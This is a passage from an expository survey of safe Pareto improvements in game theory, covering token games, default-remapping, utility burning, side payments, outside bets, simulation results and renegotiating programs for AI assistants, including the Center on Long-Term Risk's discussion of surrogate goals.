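The straight lines are necessary because the players choose their symbols knowing what each symbol leads to. If a player could prove what she would have done without an agreement, her incentives would no longer matter. In what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call default-remapping, the players reveal their default actions and commit to a lottery for each outcome that those actions would have produced.

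They can then replace outcomes one by one again. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a safe improvement exists whenever some outcome of the reduced game is not Pareto-optimal in the feasible set. They need only the assumption about dominated actions, because nobody plays a second game that has to resemble the first. In the Demand Game, the countries can replace war with (1,1) and leave the other outcomes alone. The two countries in the Seaway Dispute can do better than with a token game:

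| Default outcome | Token game | Default-remapping |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 3.5, 3.5 |

If the default is the mixed equilibrium, each country now expects 3.5 instead of the token game's 2.92, and the risk of war disappears.

A player's default has to be something that the players can't adjust once they know about the agreement, so her word about it is not enough. If Aliceland and Bobbesia could just report what they would have done, each would report a demand, since a clash of demands would no longer lead to war. They would always get (1,1), and a country that would have won 2 would lose by signing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld admit that a fixed default is a strong assumption, but suggest that it holds for a player who is known to copy a public figure or to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. It may also hold for computer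 programs that read each other's code. The renegotiation method in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* inspired Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version.

#### When only one player can reveal her default

If only one player can reveal her default, the incentives of the others still matter. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a game from Oesterheld and Conitzer about two robots that share a resource. Each robot works on project 1 or project 2. Robot 1 also decides whether to steal from the resource or refrain, and robot 2 decides whether to control access tightly or leave it free. Two of the four combinations of these decisions matter most:

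| | Robot 1 steals, robot 2 controls access | Robot 1 refrains, robot 2 leaves access free |
|---|---|---|
| **Both work on project 1** | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| **Robot 1 on project 1, robot 2 on project 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **Robot 1 on project 2, robot 2 on project 1** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Both work on project 2** | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Whatever the projects, the payoffs are (6,0) if robot 1 steals while access is free, and (0,0) if it refrains under tight control.

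By default, robot 1 steals because stealing is strictly dominant, and robot 2 responds with tight control. Nobody knows which projects the robots would choose. Player 1 can commit her robot not to steal, and to work on whichever project it would have chosen by default. Free access then strictly dominates tight control for player 2. Each of his payoffs is exactly 1 higher than in the matching default outcome, so his robot should also choose its default project.

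Player 1's new payoffs aren't a linear function of her default payoffs, because her two default payoffs of 1 become 3 and 2. This is harmless because her robot's choice of project is already settled and she doesn't need a reason to repeat it. Only player 2's payoffs have to keep their structure. Even so, finding such an improvement is NP-hard with just two players, because player 1 has to find actions that reproduce player 2's incentives. When everyone can reveal their default, the players only have to check whether each outcome has a better lottery, which takes polynomial time.

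## Widening the feasible set with burned utility, transfers and outside bets

So far, token games could pay out only through lotteries over the original game's outcomes. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players commit to destroying some of their own utility, paying each other, or trading with someone outside the game. Each of these commitments enlarges the feasible set. The players still choose the symbols themselves, so each player's new payoffs must lie on a rising straight line.

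The first two powers are easy to compare in a version of Chicken where player 2 has an extra action:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Swerving strictly dominates conceding for player 2, so by default the drivers play the Chicken game with the −9 collision. An agreement can still have player 2 concede, which gives a total payoff of 8, while no other outcome totals more than 6.

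Lotteries alone cannot produce a safe token game here. The profile (1,5) is Pareto-optimal, because no other outcome gives player 2 as much as 5, so it must stay fixed. Player 1's payoff of 1 lies between −9 and 3, so her whole line is fixed. Player 2's line could still raise his lower payoffs towards 5, but then a clash of symbols would have to give him more than −9 while giving her exactly −9. No lottery can do this, because any chance of avoiding the collision raises her payoff too.

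### Burning utility

Player 1 could solve the problem by throwing her share of the benefit away. If players can bind themselves to destroy utility, for example by burning money, every profile below a feasible one also becomes feasible. Player 2's payoffs can then follow the line 5v/7 + 10/7, where v is his default payoff:

| Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 5, 2.14 | Player 2 concedes with probability 4/7 and otherwise dares alone |
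| 3, 3 | 3, 3.57 | Player 2 concedes with probability 2/7 and otherwise dares alone |
| 1, 5 | 1, 5 | Player 2 dares alone |
| −9, −9 | −9, −5 | They collide with probability 5/7; otherwise player 2 dares alone and player 1 destroys 10 |

In the last row, player 1 gets −9 whether or not they collide. She can't keep the 10, because a clash would then be less bad for her than it is by default, giving her more reason to choose the daring symbol. If the default is the mixed equilibrium, player 2's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.33 and player 1's stays at 2.67.

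Leaving aside agreements on a single lottery, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that burning allows a safe token game in a two-player game in exactly two cases. In the first, no outcome of the reduced game is Pareto-optimal in the feasible set. In the second, exactly one payoff profile of the reduced game is Pareto-optimal in that set, and it gives some player her highest payoff in the reduced game, where her payoff varies. Without burning, there is sometimes no safe token game in the second case because the only way to help one player also helps the other, a difficulty that burning removes.

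It follows that burning never helps both players in a two-player game where lotteries alone can't help (their Corollary 1). In such a game, the single Pareto-optimal profile gives one player her highest payoff and the other a payoff somewhere in the middle of his range, since otherwise lotteries would have been enough. The second player's line therefore can't change. Although he may have to destroy utility for the first player's benefit, he ends up with the same payoff he would have got by default, so he is indifferent to signing.

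Souza and Rêgo (2012), in *Mixed Equilibrium*, give a different reason to burn money. They work out when raising one of a player's own payoffs lowers her expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium of a two-by-two game. This happens in Chicken. If player 1 committed to destroying an extra 10 after any collision, her collision payoff would fall from −9 to −19. In the new mixed equilibrium, player 2 would dare with probability 1/11 instead of 1/6, and player 1's expected payoff would rise from 2.67 to 2.82. But she gains only if the drivers play the mixed equilibrium, an assumption that a safe token game does not require.

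### Paying each other

Now suppose that the players can pay each other, and that a payment of any size lowers the payer's utility by exactly as much as it raises the recipient's. Their utilities then have a common unit, so the sum is the amount they have to divide. A payoff profile is feasible whenever its total lies between the lowest and highest totals in the game, however that total is divided between the players.

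Burning utility adds nothing useful when players can already make payments to each other. It would only add payoff profiles whose totals are below the lowest total in the game, and any such profile leaves at least one player worse off than the default outcome, whatever that default is.

In the version of Chicken where player 2 can concede, the drivers can now divide the 8 as they like, so both can gain. For example, both can use the line 0.5v + 2.5:

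| Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him 3 |
| 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him 4 |
| 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him 5 |
| −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They collide with probability 5/12 and both swerve with probability 7/12 |

Every incentive is half as strong as before, so the drivers should choose as they would have by default. In the mixed equilibrium, each would have an expected payoff of 3.83 instead of 2.67.

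The third row shows what payments add. Lotteries and burning could not improve on (1,5) because it was Pareto-optimal. With payments, only profiles with the highest total payoff are Pareto-optimal, and the total for (1,5) is 2 below the highest.

For any number of players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find two situations in which payments allow a safe improvement. If no outcome of the reduced game has the highest total payoff in the full game, every player's payoffs can rise by the same small amount. If some outcomes do have the highest total, the payoffs in those outcomes can't change. A safe improvement then exists only if some player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is her highest or lowest in the reduced game, and she gets a different payoff in at least one other outcome of that game. Her other payoffs can then rise while everyone else's stay fixed.

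Their Asymmetric Chicken is an example of the second situation. It is the Chicken game with the −9 collision, without the option to concede, except that player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 when she dares alone. That outcome, (6,1), has the game's only total of 7, so it is fixed. It gives player 1 her highest payoff, but player 2's payoff of 1 lies between −9 and 3. Only player 1 can gain, and her best line is 0.8v + 1.2:

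| Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers could do |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1 | 6, 1 | Player 1 dares alone |
| 1, 5 | 2, 5 | Player 1 dares alone and pays player 2 4 |
| 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 | Player 1 dares alone with probability 0.6; otherwise both swerve; player 1 pays 1.2 |
| −9, −9 | −6, −9 | They collide with probability 0.88; otherwise player 1 dares alone; player 2 pays 1.2 |

In the second row, player 2 would have won by default. Player 1 values winning more than he does, so she buys the victory from him at a price that leaves him with the same payoff of 5. He can't charge more, because a higher payoff for winning would give him more reason to dare.

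Neither driver has a dominated action in this game. Lotteries, burning utility, and giving representatives new utilities over existing actions all fail because they depend on better outcomes that the players would not reach by default. Payments can improve on the outcomes that survive the elimination of dominated actions without relying on other outcomes.

Payments also make an improvement easier to compute. The linear program for the Seaway Dispute needed 64 lottery probabilities to check that every new profile was feasible. With payments, the program only has to compare totals, so its only unknowns are the two slopes and two constants.

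Players can promise payments without a token game. *Transformations of normal form games by preplay offers for payments among players* (2012) characterises the payoff tables that players can create by making binding offers to pay one another for taking particular actions. These offers move utility between players but leave each outcome's total unchanged. In Chicken, the drivers would still lose 18 between them in a collision, so the offers would have to prevent it by changing the drivers' incentives. Somebody would then have to predict how the drivers would respond.

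### Selling a bet to an outsider

In ordinary Chicken, payments between the drivers don't help. The outcomes (5,1), (3,3) and (1,5) all have the highest total payoff, 6, and each driver's payoff varies among them, so both lines are fixed. The drivers would still like to avoid the collision, where the total is −18.

They could agree to swerve after a clash of symbols and then get rid of the extra 24, so that the clash was still worth −9 to each. But they can't keep the 24 or give it to anyone they care about, because the clash would no longer deter them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling it in advance:

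1. The drivers agree to announce symbols for daring or swerving, and then both to swerve whatever the symbols are, which gives them 3 each.
2. They agree to settle up so that each ends with the payoff the symbols stand for. If only player 1 chooses the daring symbol, player 2 pays her 2, and they end with (5,1). If both choose it, each pays 12 to the holder of a security, a tradable contract, and they end with (−9,−9).
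3. They sell the security to an outside bettor and agree to split the price equally.
4. They choose their symbols and carry out the agreement.

The players always play an outcome with the highest total. The holder receives that total minus the total of the outcome the symbols stand for.

A bettor who expects the mixed equilibrium assigns probability 1/36 to both drivers choosing the daring symbol, so the security is worth 24/36, or 2/3, to that bettor. If the bettor pays that much, each driver gets an extra 1/3 whatever happens, which leaves the drivers' incentives unchanged. If they play the mixed equilibrium, their expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the same as if they had agreed to swerve.

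The same happens whenever the price equals the security's expected value and the bettor's probabilities are right. The players always play an outcome with the highest total, and on average they get back from the bettor what they pay out. Competition between bettors with the same beliefs could push the price that high. A lower price gives the bettor more of the gain, but any positive price makes the arrangement a safe improvement for the players.

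Aliceland and Bobbesia could also use this scheme, if they could make such payments. Their token games failed because all their peaceful outcomes were Pareto-optimal, and payments between them would fail because those outcomes all have the highest total. A security that pays 8 after a clash of demands would be worth 1/2 under their mixed equilibrium, where war has a probability of 1/16. Each country would then expect 1 instead of 0.75, the same as when the commissions pursued false utilities, but neither country would have to check what the other's commission really wanted.

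#### Keeping the sale from affecting play

The scheme is safe only if selling the security doesn't change how the players choose their symbols. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make three assumptions to ensure this.

The players make no other commitments before the sale. Otherwise they could raise the price by committing to strategies that make a clash more likely.

The bettor can't influence play after buying the security. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study how much an outsider can do just by promising payments. In Chicken, an outsider could promise player 1 a payment of 11 if they collide and player 2 a payment of 3 if both swerve. Daring would become strictly dominant for player 1 and swerving for player 2, so the players would reach (5,1) and the outsider would pay nothing. If the bettor could make such promises, they would prefer to cause a collision. Promising each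 player 11 if they collide would make the daring symbol strictly dominant for both, and the bettor would collect 24 and pay out 22.

Finally, the players don't learn anything from the price. A high price would suggest that the bettor expects a clash, so one driver might back down. To avoid this, the players can leave the money in escrow with a third party who keeps the amount secret until the players have chosen their symbols.

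#### When a bet is available

Suppose the bettor thinks every outcome of the reduced game is possible and will pay something for any security with a positive expected value. Then a safe improvement exists unless all those outcomes have the same total payoff and no eliminated outcome has a higher total. The holder of the security never owes anything, so even a very cautious bettor should offer a small amount for it.

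The bettor is making an ordinary gamble and needs probabilities, but the players don't. If nobody will assign probabilities, two groups playing separate games can swap securities. For example, each pair of drivers pays the other pair after a clash. Each group might receive something and can't lose by the swap, although its gain is now uncertain.

The players receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out when things go badly, which is the reverse of insurance. The drivers avoid the collision, but a clash still leaves each of them with about −8.67, so they must be able to make a payment that is almost as bad for them as the collision. For two countries, this could mean a payment as bad as a war. If they couldn't afford it, or expected to get out of it, the clash would no longer deter them. The assumption that people can transfer any amount of utility without loss is therefore most doubtful in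 the cases where the scheme offers the largest gains.

### How often each method works

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared the methods, except outside bets, on the 350,000 random two-player games described earlier. They measured each improvement by how much it raises the players' total payoff if all outcomes of the reduced game are equally likely. Each payoff is between 0 and 1, so the total can be at most 2. The table shows the average gain over all games, counting games without an improvement as zero.

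| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Single lottery | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Single lottery with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |
| New utilities for representatives | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| New utilities, with copies of actions allowed | 7.4% | 0.048 |
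| New utilities with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |

In the second-last row, the players can give their representatives several copies of an action and attach different utilities to each.

Payments help far more in token games than elsewhere, but most of the additional improvements benefit only one player. Token games with payments benefited one player alone in 33.0% of all games and both players in 13.3%. In a random game, a single outcome has the highest total payoff. If that outcome survives elimination, its payoffs are fixed, but it is often one player's best outcome, and then she can gain while the other player's payoffs stay the same. The improvements are also smaller, averaging about 0.33 where token games with payments work, compared with 0.51 for token games that use only lotteries.

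Burning raises the success rate of token games by 1.6 percentage points. All of the added successes are improvements for one player, as Corollary 1 implies. The players would also have to agree on one of the available improvements, and payments tend to make that bargaining harder.

Drawing payoffs from a normal distribution instead gave a similar pattern. Outside bets didn't need a simulation, because the theorem shows that they almost always work in random games like these. They fail only if elimination leaves a single outcome and that outcome already has the highest total.

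#### A stronger assumption about dominance

These results assume that players discard an action only if a single other action strictly dominates it. But a mixture of actions can dominate an action even when no single action does. Suppose the opponent has two actions, and a player has one action that yields 4 against either, a second that yields 10 against the first and 0 against the second, and a third that yields 0 against the first and 10 against the second. Neither the second nor the third action dominates the one that yields 4, but a fair coin toss between them has an expected payoff of 5 whatever the opponent does.

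If players discard these actions as well, the share of games in which token games work rises from 9.0% to 13.5%. With burning it rises from 10.6% to 16.4%, and with payments from 46.3% to 51.6%. Across all eight methods, the relative increase is between 11% and 54%. Removing more actions usually leaves fewer outcomes that fix the players' lines, but it can also remove the need for an improvement, for example when the only remaining outcome is already every player's favourite in the whole game.

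The stronger assumption is less reliable for human players. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, analysed an experiment by Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang and found that participants were about twice as likely to play an action dominated only by a mixture as one dominated by a pure action.

#### Random games and real disputes

The percentages depend on the sizes of the games. Alon and colleagues show that in a random n×n game, the probability that either player has an action strictly dominated by another is at most 2n(n − 1)/2ⁿ. This bound is 28% for a 9×9 game and less than 0.1% for a 20×20 game. Methods that depend on dominated actions would therefore almost never work in larger random games. Token games with payments would be less affected, since they can work even when no action is dominated.

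Choosing realistic games might not help the other methods. Alon and colleagues compared random 3×3 games with 86 games from laboratory experiments, and elimination removed fewer actions from the laboratory games.

Random payoffs also lack structure that real disputes often have. For *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues collected 122 types of game from several hundred books and papers. They concluded that drawing payoffs uniformly would produce a game of any of these types with probability zero, and they warn against using an algorithm's performance on random games to predict how it will do on real problems.

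Exact ties in total payoff matter most for token games with payments. Two random outcomes almost never have the same total, but outcomes often do when people divide something of fixed value, as in the Demand Game and ordinary Chicken. The 46.3% figure therefore supports the claim that payments extend the reach of token games, but it is a poor estimate of how often two parties fighting over a fixed prize could use such games with payments. Those parties are more likely to need an outside bettor.

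## Choosing among safe improvements and getting them adopted

Two countries that agree to replace a war with something harmless can still disagree about what should replace it. In the token game that uses only their armed actions, Aliceland and Bobbesia can replace the war, worth (−3,−3), with (1,1), (2,0), (0,2) or any lottery over these outcomes. All of these replacements are safe, and no lottery improves on any of them. Aliceland would most like (2,0) and Bobbesia (0,2). If each parliament's instruction takes effect only if the other parliament gives the same one, and they name different replacements, the commissions play the original game and may go to war.

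Oesterheld and Conitzer call the problem of choosing among safe improvements the SPI selection problem. They point out that a game can have exponentially many safe improvements that nobody can safely improve further, so players may not even be able to list their options. Players may also not know which improvement they prefer. In the Seaway Dispute, a country does better with the map 0.6v + 2 than with v + 1 if its expected default payoff is below 2.5. But players turn to safe improvements because they can't agree on such expectations, or don't have any.

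### Going along with the other player's choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could go along with whatever safe improvement the other demands, provided that nobody can safely improve on it further. In the armed Demand Game, this always pays. The table gives each country's gain in the cases where the commissions would have gone to war, assuming that two countries that both go along settle on (1,1):

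| | Bobbesia insists on its favourite | Bobbesia goes along |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland insists on its favourite** | 0, 0 | 5, 3 |
| **Aliceland goes along** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

A country that goes along gains at least 3. But if it expects the other to go along, it gains more by insisting, so the countries are playing Chicken again. This version is milder than the original because the worst result is the war they would have had anyway.

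If both countries go along, neither makes a demand for the other to follow, so they need another way to choose an improvement. If the game is symmetric, a symmetric improvement such as (1,1) may be a focal point. But symmetry doesn't always single out one improvement. In the Seaway Dispute, for example, 0.6v + 2 and v + 1 both treat the two countries alike.

A player can also gain nothing by agreeing to a safe improvement. In Asymmetric Chicken, payments let player 1 gain while player 2 gets exactly what he would have got by default. She can't safely pay him to agree, because if she paid him 0.1 in advance, she would end up with 5.9 instead of 6 whenever she would have won by default.

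### How often the players' favourites conflict

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured the problem in their 350,000 random games, again treating all outcomes of the reduced game as equally likely. They counted a game as a conflict when both players could gain but had different favourites. For each conflict, they calculated what share of her largest possible gain a player keeps if the other gets his favourite, which is roughly what going along is worth to her. They did the same for the Nash bargaining solution, a compromise that maximises the product of the two players' gains.

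| Method | Conflicts, share of all games | Conflicts, share of games where both can gain | Kept under the other's favourite | Kept under the Nash compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lottery | 2.7% | 35% | 14% | 67% |
| Single lottery with payments | 5.4% | 53% | 10% | 55% |
| Token game | 3.2% | 39% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with burning | 3.2% | 39% | 14% | 68% |
| Token game with payments | 8.3% | 63% | 9% | 62% |
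| New utilities for representatives | 0.2% | 3% | 46% | 82% |
| New utilities, with copies of actions allowed | 0.7% | 9% | 75% | 92% |
| New utilities with payments | 7.4% | 61% | 7% | 54% |

New utilities cause few conflicts without payments, probably because the players are limited to existing outcomes and so have few improvements to choose from. Payments make conflicts more common with every method. They also reduce what a player keeps by going along, because the other player can use them to take most of the gain. In token games with payments, a player who goes along keeps only 9% of the most she could gain, while the Nash compromise would give her about seven times as much. Three other standard bargaining solutions gave results very similar to Nash's.

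Real players would probably find it harder to agree than these figures suggest, because the calculation assumes that each player knows how much the other values every improvement. In practice, those values depend on what each player privately expects to happen by default, and she may misrepresent that expectation.

### Alternatives to the default

A player may refuse a safe improvement even if it is the only one available, because she may have other options besides it and the default, which is worse for her. For example, Aliceland could commit unconditionally to an armed demand and hope that Bobbesia backs down. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that wants to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, discusses this objection in its research agenda and credits it to Caspar Oesterheld. One answer is to find a change that improves on any strategies the players might be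 considering, without singling out a default.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) attempt this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their model, players submit programs that can read each other's code. Each player has probabilistic beliefs about the other's program and chooses the program with the highest expected utility given those beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong, so the programs can clash.

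In their example, two people have AI assistants negotiate the time of a meeting:

| What the assistants choose | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots, so no meeting | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each person expects the other's assistant to demand its owner's favourite slot, but to give way to a program that never yields. Each person then does best by submitting such a program. One assistant insists on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, so no meeting takes place.

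### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé let each player add a renegotiation routine to her default program, the one she would otherwise have submitted. If both programs have such a routine, they compute what the two default programs would do against each other. If that outcome is inefficient and both routines propose the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they act as the default programs would have.

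Adding the routine can't hurt a player unless the other punishes her for it. If the proposals differ, she gets what she would have got anyway, and if they match, she gets at least as much. The players therefore have to be certain that nobody will treat a program worse merely because it includes the renegotiation routine. An indifferent player is assumed to add the routine.

The players still have to propose the same improvement. If player 1 proposes (3,1) and player 2 proposes (1,3), they again fail to agree. To make agreement easier, each program can announce a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome that no other outcome in the overlap Pareto-improves on. The players don't have to bargain over this rule, because a player who dislikes it can compensate by announcing a different set.

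After a clash in the scheduling game, player 1 can offer every feasible outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1, from (1,1) to (3,1). She concedes little by this, since player 2 would also get 1 from player 1's favourite slot. Player 2 can likewise offer every feasible outcome from (1,1) to (1,3). The two sets share only (1,1), so the assistants book slot 3. Player 1 keeps the chance of getting her favourite slot, because the rule would have selected (3,1) if player 2 had also been willing to accept it.

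#### What the players can be sure of getting

The payoff of 1 is each player's lowest payoff in any Pareto-efficient outcome. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call the profile of these lowest payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. They prove that a player never expects to lose by extending her offers in this way, and that if both players do, each gets at least this minimum. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's suggestion, the method doesn't require a player to accept whatever the other demands.

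The offers have to depend on the other player's program. Suppose that against some program, player 1 would have renegotiated to (2,0.8). If she added (1,1) to her set, the rule might pick it, and she would get 1 instead of 2. Her program therefore computes the payoff she would have got without the extra offers and adds only outcomes that give her at least that much. Here, those outcomes give her at least 2 and player 2 exactly 1.

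Offering more generous outcomes could backfire. If player 1 added (2,2), player 2 would have a reason to stop accepting (3,1) and hold out for (2,2). The proof relies on three conditions that rule out such reactions and related problems:

- Each player is certain that programs that never renegotiate will treat her program as they would treat her default program.
- She is certain that the other program will not withdraw any of its offers because of hers. The only change it may make is to accept some of her extra outcomes.
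- If the players add outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the rule's current choice, the rule's new choice is no worse for anyone.

A player who is otherwise indifferent must also choose the larger set of offers. Under these conditions, the guarantee holds even if the players are badly wrong about each other's programs. Matthew Rabin found in 1991 that players who talk before a game get at least the same minimum if they know each other's strategies, but may get less if their beliefs are mistaken.

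In the Chicken game with the −9 collision, each driver's minimum is 1, her payoff when she swerves and the other dares. Renegotiation therefore leaves neither driver worse off than if she had given in completely. But with lotteries alone, the drivers can get (1,1) only by still colliding one time in six and both swerving otherwise. Replacing the collision with (3,3) would be much better for both, but they might not agree to it.

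#### Why the guarantee is no stronger

The 2024 version of the paper proves that renegotiating repeatedly, with each round improving on the last, may gain the players little. Suppose each player in the scheduling game expects the other to make increasingly generous offers and, in the last round, probably to accept an outcome just short of her own favourite. Her best plan is then to concede as little as possible in each round and wait. If both do this, they finish barely above (1,1).

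The proof holds for any fixed number of rounds, in bargaining problems where no two players can both get their best payoffs. For any margin, however small, some beliefs satisfy the conditions and leave the players no more than that far above the minimum.

### When a fallback makes players demand more

The guarantee compares programs while holding each player's beliefs fixed. But players who expect a harmless fallback may submit more demanding programs, which can cause clashes that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose both drivers in Chicken know that a clash will give them (1,1) instead of a collision. Daring now gives a driver 5 rather than 3 if the other swerves, and the same 1 as swerving if the other dares. Both drivers may therefore always dare and get 1 each, less than the 2.67 they would expect in the original mixed equilibrium.

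The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects players to join a safe improvement only if joining doesn't lead the others to demand more, and it considers two ways to make that condition precise:

- **Participation independence:** a player makes the same demands as she would have made if the other had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** she makes the same demands as she would have made if she had known beforehand that the other would not take part.

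A driver can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose she thinks the other driver will dare half the time. Without a fallback, she swerves, because swerving is worth 2 to her and daring is worth −2. With a fallback that she thinks he is 90% likely to accept, whether or not he dares, daring is worth 2.5, so she submits a program that always dares. The program's demand doesn't depend on whether he takes part, but she would have swerved if she had known that he wouldn't. If he refuses the fallback and dares, they collide.

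Participation independence ensures that a player who joins has a bargaining position no worse than if she had refused. It holds automatically in DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's model, where players choose their programs independently and the default demands don't change when the other program renegotiates. Foreknowledge independence would also prevent the fallback from causing more conflict with players who refuse it. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds the argument for requiring foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers think it is important.

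#### Doubts about the no-punishment conditions

Lukas Finnveden has pointed out a weakness in the guarantee. The extended program offers its fallback to any program that renegotiates in the same way, however greedy that program is. In the scheduling game, player 2 could refuse everything except (1,3) and the fallback, knowing that he would get 1 instead of 0 if player 1 didn't give in. So he may have a reason to withdraw other offers once she extends hers, but the proof assumes he won't.

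The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks a player could prevent this by offering the fallback only to programs that don't bargain harder because of it, but has yet to confirm that the proof works under this condition. Another difficulty is that players who refuse to renegotiate might bargain harder against everyone willing to renegotiate, without examining how each program behaves. They might even ignore those details on purpose, for fear that a cleverly written program would exploit them.

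A conditional offer also requires players to verify what each other's programs would have done in other circumstances. For AI systems, the Center is investigating whether a surrogate goal could remove this requirement. A developer would give a system an additional goal, so that others threaten that goal instead of what the developer originally cared about. The system would concede no more or less than before. Other parties might then only have to check that the system's goals had changed.

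The order of decisions may matter. A system that adopts the surrogate goal before choosing its demands has a reason not to inflate those demands, because it cares about the threats they provoke. The developer lacks that reason if it fixes the demands first, knowing that any threats will target a goal it doesn't care about.
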